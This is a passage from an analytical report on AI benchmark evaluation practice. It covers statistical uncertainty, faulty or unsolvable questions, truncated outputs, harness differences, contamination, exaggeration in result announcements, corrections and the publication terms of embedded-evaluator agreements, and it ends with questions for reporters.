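where r is the correlation between their results, question by question. Suppose each model has a standard error of 3.5 points. If we ignore the correlation, the margin of error on the gap is 9.7 points. If r is 0.5, the margin is 6.9, so an eight-point lead is no longer within the range of chance. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the evaluator publishes each model's result on every question.

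NIST, the US standards institute, has applied more elaborate statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It reports that these methods often measure the uncertainty more precisely.

An average also hides whether a model fails the same tasks each time. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, recommends running each task several times to find out. Users can work around an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks, but not one whose failures are unpredictable.

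### Two harnesses

NAAIMES advises evaluators to score every model's output by the same rules, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show why a report should include results from both a common harness and one the developer chose.

A developer could adjust its harness to fit the test. To prevent this, NAAIMES suggests splitting the questions into separate sets: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls these proportions a rule of thumb. On a 200-question test, this split would leave only 40 to 60 questions for the score. With 50 questions and a score of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 points, twice as large as with all 200.

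### A 200-question example

Suppose a model passes 110 of 200 questions. Its developer could announce a score of 55%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 62%. But ten of the questions have no solution, and the output limit cut off 30 of the other answers. The scorer marked all 40 as failures. (An agent that submitted blank answers scored zero, so the floor is not a problem.)

The evaluator first removes the ten unsolvable questions, which raises the score to 110 out of 190, or 57.9%. Someone who doesn't know which questions the model failed should decide what to remove, because it is tempting to call a hard question faulty.

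If all 30 unfinished answers had been completed correctly, the score would be 140 out of 190, or 73.7%. Without a rerun, the evaluator should therefore report a range of 58% to 74%. Leaving out the unfinished answers would give 110 out of 160, or 69%, but this is probably too high because harder questions tend to need longer answers.

The evaluator reruns the 30 questions with four times the limit. The scorer marks 14 answers right and 12 wrong, and four are still unfinished. The score is now between 124 and 128 out of 190.

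Reviewers then read 40 of the 124 passes and 40 of the 62 finished failures. They find that three of the passes were wrong and two of the failures were right. If the samples are typical, the scorer accepted about nine wrong answers (124 × 3/40) and rejected about three right ones (62 × 2/40), so the number of correct answers falls by about six.

| Stage | Correct answers | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
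| As first marked | 110 | 200 | 55.0% |
| Without unsolvable questions | 110 | 190 | 57.9% |
| After the rerun | 124 to 128 | 190 | 65.3% to 67.4% |
| After the review of marks | about 118 to 122 | 190 | 62.0% to 64.1% |

If the reviewers had read only failures, they would have raised the score to at least 67% instead of lowering it to 62%.

With 190 questions, the margin of error is about seven points. The reviewers checked only 80 marks, which widens the margin to about eight. The evaluator should report a score of 62% to 64% on the sound questions, and a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 72% for how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. The original 55% falls inside that interval, but it is a worse estimate because it includes known mistakes. The report should also give the original score so that readers can see how much the corrections changed it.

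### The audit trail

Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, any unstated requirements that the tests assume, and the steps taken against leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also give the score on that part.

Outsiders also need the prompts and outputs. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of the model's answers and of any model that graded them, along with the model version, settings and test code version. Evaluators should also record which company ran the model, because the same model may perform worse when another company runs it with different settings.

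Removing faulty tasks can change more than accuracy scores. The Princeton researchers measured how well agents predicted their own failures. Almost every agent did better on this measure after the researchers removed TauBench tasks with known marking errors, because the faulty answer key had made agents that were confident and right look overconfident.

Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a coding test called Expert-SWE (Internal). It did not describe the test's tasks or give any rival's score, so nobody outside the company could check the result.

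### Six proposals

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for judging benchmarks, drawn up after interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and AI researchers. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2. NAAIMES's later guidance builds on it.

| Proposal | Mainly for | Some of what it asks for |
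|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | People who build benchmarks | Lowest and highest possible scores, human and random scores, working code, protection against leaks |
| Miller | People who analyse results | Standard errors, question-by-question comparisons, enough questions to detect the expected difference |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues) | People who build tests for agents | An oracle solver, answers the agent can't reach, estimates of how much any remaining flaws matter |
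| Bean and colleagues | People who build benchmarks | A definition of the ability, checks on format, unpublished questions, an analysis of errors |
| AI 800-2 (NIST) | People who run evaluations | Results for each question, transcripts, carefully qualified claims |
| Ganhotra | Anyone who publishes a leaderboard | An audit trail and a clean-subset score |

No single proposal is enough. A benchmark with sound questions can still give a misleading score if someone runs it with too small an output limit, and neither the Agentic Benchmark Checklist nor Bean and colleagues' checklists specifically mention that limit. Miller's formulas measure only chance variation, so for a large test with a faulty scorer, they would put a narrow interval around a wrong score.

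Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for every item skipped. Similarly, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compares its own benchmark with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and names the lack of human results as the main gap.

### How often evaluators follow these rules

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models and looked for the settings needed to repeat each test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the output limit was missing for 95.6%. Anyone who suspects that a low score came from cut-off answers therefore usually can't check. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because their database may lack settings described only in a paper's appendix.

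In 180 cases where developers and outside evaluators had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries included about 17% of them.

Independent results were also rare, with only one party reporting a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. But such differences appeared in only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party, so it is unclear how often published scores conflict.

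Benchmark builders do only slightly better. Of the 24 benchmarks in the BetterBench study, 14 came with no repeated runs and no measure of uncertainty. Only three provided an easy way to reproduce all the original results. In Bean and colleagues' later and much larger review, most papers also lacked statistical comparisons.

### Published questions leak and private ones escape scrutiny

Publishing everything makes a test easier to check but also easier to train on. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two popular coding tests, which found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most like the models' training data and those least like it. Some of that gap may be because common problems are also easier.

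BetterBench recommends encrypting a benchmark's questions or adding a unique string of characters that developers can use to find the test in their training data and remove it. But the benchmark's creators can't force developers to remove it.

Private questions are much less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them for errors. FutureHouse found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Unless NIST lets others inspect that data, people who use the scores will have to trust NIST's own checks.

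A reasonable compromise is to split the questions at random, publish one half with the models' outputs, and keep the other half private. A few outside auditors could read the private half in confidence, and the evaluator could publish it once the test is retired. The two halves should be about equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen it. (ARC-AGI-3 doesn't allow this comparison, because its private games are harder.) With 100 questions in each half and scores around 60%, though, the gap would have to be at least about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance.

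### Costs and incentives

Testing with a larger budget or a second harness can be expensive. ARC Prize's two runs of Astra at maximum effort cost about $43,000 together. Evaluators can save money by rerunning only the questions with unfinished answers. In the 200-question example, that means rerunning 30 questions instead of all 200. Unfinished answers tend to be the longest, however, so token use falls by less than those numbers suggest.

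Repeated attempts at each question also bring diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%, and answering each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Using four times as many questions instead would take the same number of answers and cut the variance to a quarter, but someone would have to write and check the extra questions.

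| Check | Guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solve every question | Both understatement and overstatement | Expert time or a solver program |
| Run an agent that does nothing | Overstatement | Almost none |
| Rerun unfinished answers | Understatement | Tokens |
| Read random failures | Understatement | Expert time |
| Read random passes | Overstatement | Expert time |
| Use a second metric | Both | Little, if the outputs are saved |
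| Report uncertainty | Both | Almost none |
| Use two harnesses | Both | A second full run |
| Keep some questions private | Overstatement | Less outside scrutiny |
| Publish the clean-subset score, prompts and outputs | Both | Risk of leaks |

Unsolvable questions appear under both because they lowered scores in Apple's study but raised GPT-4's on the MIT exam.

A company launching a model has an incentive to run only the checks that could raise its score, and a critic has an incentive to run only those that could lower it. Both should therefore list every check they ran, including those that didn't change the score. NAAIMES does not say which checks evaluators should choose when money is short. Testing an agent that does nothing, counting unfinished answers and calculating error bars cost so little that even a small team has little excuse for leaving them out.

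## How results are announced, reported and corrected

A carefully checked score can still be reported under a misleading headline. Researchers have measured this in health science, where findings usually pass from a journal paper to a university press release and then to the news.

### Where health news gets its exaggerations

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the papers they described and with 668 related news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the paper's, correlations presented as causes, and results from animals, cells or simulations applied to people.

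| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated, if the release did | Stories that exaggerated, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Non-human results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

When a release kept to what the paper said, most reporters did too. At these rates, about 75 of the roughly 105 stories that overstated a cause followed a release that had already overstated it. (Sumner and colleagues also give an odds ratio of 56 for the last row, which is easy to misread. Stories were about nine times as likely to exaggerate, not 56 times.)

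The study shows an association, so it can't prove that the releases misled the reporters. A press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate an exciting finding independently. The study also measures exaggeration against the paper, which may itself overstate the results.

### A trial of more careful press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better press releases lead to better news. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, using "may" or "linked to" for a correlation and "causes" for an experiment. For the second, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions,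 and the fourth got only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers could refuse any change. People who did not know which group each release was in then coded 2,257 news items.

| What the news contained | Suggestion made | No suggestion made | Release had it | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
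| A statement on cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

The two middle columns compare the random groups. Only the four-point gain in headlines was statistically significant. The last two columns sort the releases by their actual wording, and the gaps there are much larger. These gaps are weaker evidence of cause because carefully worded releases may have differed from the rest in other ways.

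News coverage differed so little between the random groups partly because their press releases differed little. Press officers rejected many of the researchers' suggestions, and many had already written carefully without them. About 40% of releases included a statement on cause and effect when the researchers had suggested one, compared with 17% when they had not. If one in five news stories repeats such a statement from a release, that 23-point difference should produce a difference of about 4.6 points in the news. The observed difference was five points, which is consistent with careful releases producing careful news, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

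### Whether caveats get through

Reporters mostly ignore caveats. When a press release contained a statement on cause and effect, 80% of the stories left it out, but reporters almost never added one that the release lacked. Caution in the claim itself reached the news more often. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious if the release's headline was, compared with 23% if it wasn't. Anyone who wants a limitation to reach readers should therefore put it in the headline and the first sentence, with a separate caveat as a backup.

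Press officers may worry that caution will reduce coverage. In the trial, 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. Releases with suggested statements on cause and effect got coverage 53% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sumner and colleagues had found that exaggerated releases got coverage about seven percentage points more often. That difference could also be due to chance, but their margins of error include an advantage of more than 20 points. Exaggeration may therefore increase coverage a little, though neither study shows that it does.

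Habits in writing press releases can change without a rule. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of releases on observational studies explicitly warned readers about inferring causes, but more than 30% of the drafts in the trial did so before the researchers suggested anything. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports that overstatement fell after the 2014 study, though the fall may have had other causes.

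### From press offices to launch posts

AI results often reach the public without going through a press office. Apple's researchers posted a paper online, and reporters worked from its abstract. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's score in a launch post that also advertised the product. Users of X spread claims and objections within hours.

The incentives differ too, because the nine press offices had volunteered for a trial of careful wording, while an AI company's marketing staff have a model to sell. The trial also dealt with only one well-understood distinction, between correlation and cause, and there is no equally simple rule for when a puzzle score counts as evidence about "reasoning".

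Reporters probably reuse the source's wording when they cover AI too, as the stories about Apple's abstract and OpenAI's 99.9% figure suggest. The announcer's words may matter more in AI, because there is often no separate paper for a reporter to check them against.

### A title no broader than the test

For several of the disputed results, the announcer could have made a claim that was narrower and still newsworthy.

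| What was announced | A claim no broader than the test |
|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | Reasoning models from early 2025 fail on larger versions of four puzzles |
| GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a bar exam | GPT-4 scored 298 on a simulated bar exam, where 270 is the usual pass mark |
| GPT-4 scored 100% on questions from MIT courses | GPT-4 graded its own answers as correct on 288 questions, with up to 15 attempts at each |
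| GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" | GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the standard one |

The narrower versions are all 20 words or shorter, and none is weakly worded. Adams and colleagues wanted strong wording for strong evidence, and by that principle nobody needed to write that GPT-4 "may" have passed.

Naming the models tested and the date of the test keeps people from applying a result more broadly as time passes. A title that specified early 2025 would have made it harder for a blogger to turn Apple's result into a claim about all models. Whoever announces a result should also say what it does not show, in the abstract or opening paragraph. Apple's team put this warning after the conclusion.

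Reports of an uncertain estimate should include its range. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an AP story published by Scripps News, states in its one-line summary that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Writing "between 1.3 and 3 times as fast" in the summary would add only a few words and show readers how uncertain the estimate is.

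A claim can also be true but tell readers too little. According to the consultant's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in August, in the public version of a report, that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

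### Corrections beside the original claim

Corrections work best on the page where people find the original claim. That page should show the old figure, the date of each change, and whether the conclusion still stands. Otherwise a reader who remembers the first figure can't tell what happened to it. Neither OpenAI's edited post about its harness settings nor Apple's revised paper meets this standard.

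METR (2026) sets a better example. When it updated its review of an Anthropic risk report in May, it left both versions online, each with an appendix on the differences. METR recommends that readers use the original because that version assesses the report as METR first received it.

Some companies already update results after launch. OpenAI's system cards give safety scores at launch, but in 2025 the company also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to update it periodically, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. A page like that would be a good place for corrections if it kept every earlier figure.

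The announcer should also post the correction wherever the claim first spread. The Next Web did something similar when it published an article about its mistake over Astra's two scores.

### Letting the developer check first

An evaluator who shows a developer the test before publication may avoid an embarrassing mistake. OpenAI's engineers knew how their models handle private reasoning, and might have noticed that ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning. But a developer who has seen a bad score may look only for faults that lowered it, and may ask for more time while the model goes on sale.

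One option is for the developer to inspect the prompts, the output limit and the harness before the main run, when nobody knows whether a change will raise or lower the score. After the run, the developer could have a short, fixed period to report factual errors, and the evaluator could publish any objection it rejected.

METR followed part of this procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to get their approval, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But any company could withdraw partway through for any reason, which could bias a published comparison because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave.

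### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators publish

In autumn 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. These agreements mostly concern safety rather than benchmark scores, but they give the most detailed recent examples of what a developer may remove from an evaluator's report.

Anthropic announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms governing publication. OpenAI followed in November with arrangements for four evaluators. Transluce sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms.

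| Agreement | What the company can have removed | Other limits on publishing | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, October terms | Only information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | None that amounts to a veto | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
| Anthropic and METR, assessment of 5 November | Any non-public information | – | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
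| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit the conclusions |

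OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed, under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

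Broad redaction rights let Anthropic remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the November assessment, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but it left readers unable to check METR's conclusions. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement. Benchmark disputes support this view, because critics needed the researchers' data to discover that one test used only prime numbers and that MIT answers had leaked into the prompts.

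These rights do not necessarily prevent public disagreement. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was also subject to redaction. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

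The most valuable term in these agreements is therefore the evaluator's right to describe what is missing, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This right helps only if evaluators use it whenever something is missing. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so where it mentioned none, readers could not assume that nothing had been removed.

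A developer has much less to protect in an ordinary capability test, because the output limit, the number of attempts and the share of unfinished answers rarely reveal how it trained its model. Evaluators could reasonably refuse any agreement that lets a developer remove these details from their reports.

These deals have no common standard yet, as Anthropic said in September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic added that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would at least make its report easier to compare with others.

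### Questions for reporters

A reporter on a deadline can't rerun a benchmark, but can ask the people who did:

1. Which models did you test, when, and on what tasks?
2. What share of the failures were answers that the output limit cut off?
3. Could a person solve every item with only the information the model had?
4. Did the scores you compare come from the same harness, effort setting and number of attempts?
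5. What is the percentage a share of, or which group does the percentile refer to?
6. Who or what marked the answers, and did anyone check a sample of both passes and failures?
7. Did the developer see the results before publication, and what changed afterwards?

Asking the fourth question on launch day would have exposed the flawed comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, and asking the fifth would have exposed the flawed bar exam percentile. Asking the second and third would have exposed two faults in Apple's study, but a reporter would also have needed to ask whether the models failed on puzzles without those faults.

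If nobody answers in time, the reporter can say so in the story, as VentureBeat did when Apple's team didn't reply. Reporters should ask the same questions about a rebuttal. Asking Lawsen how many trials the program-writing test included would have shown how little it could refute.
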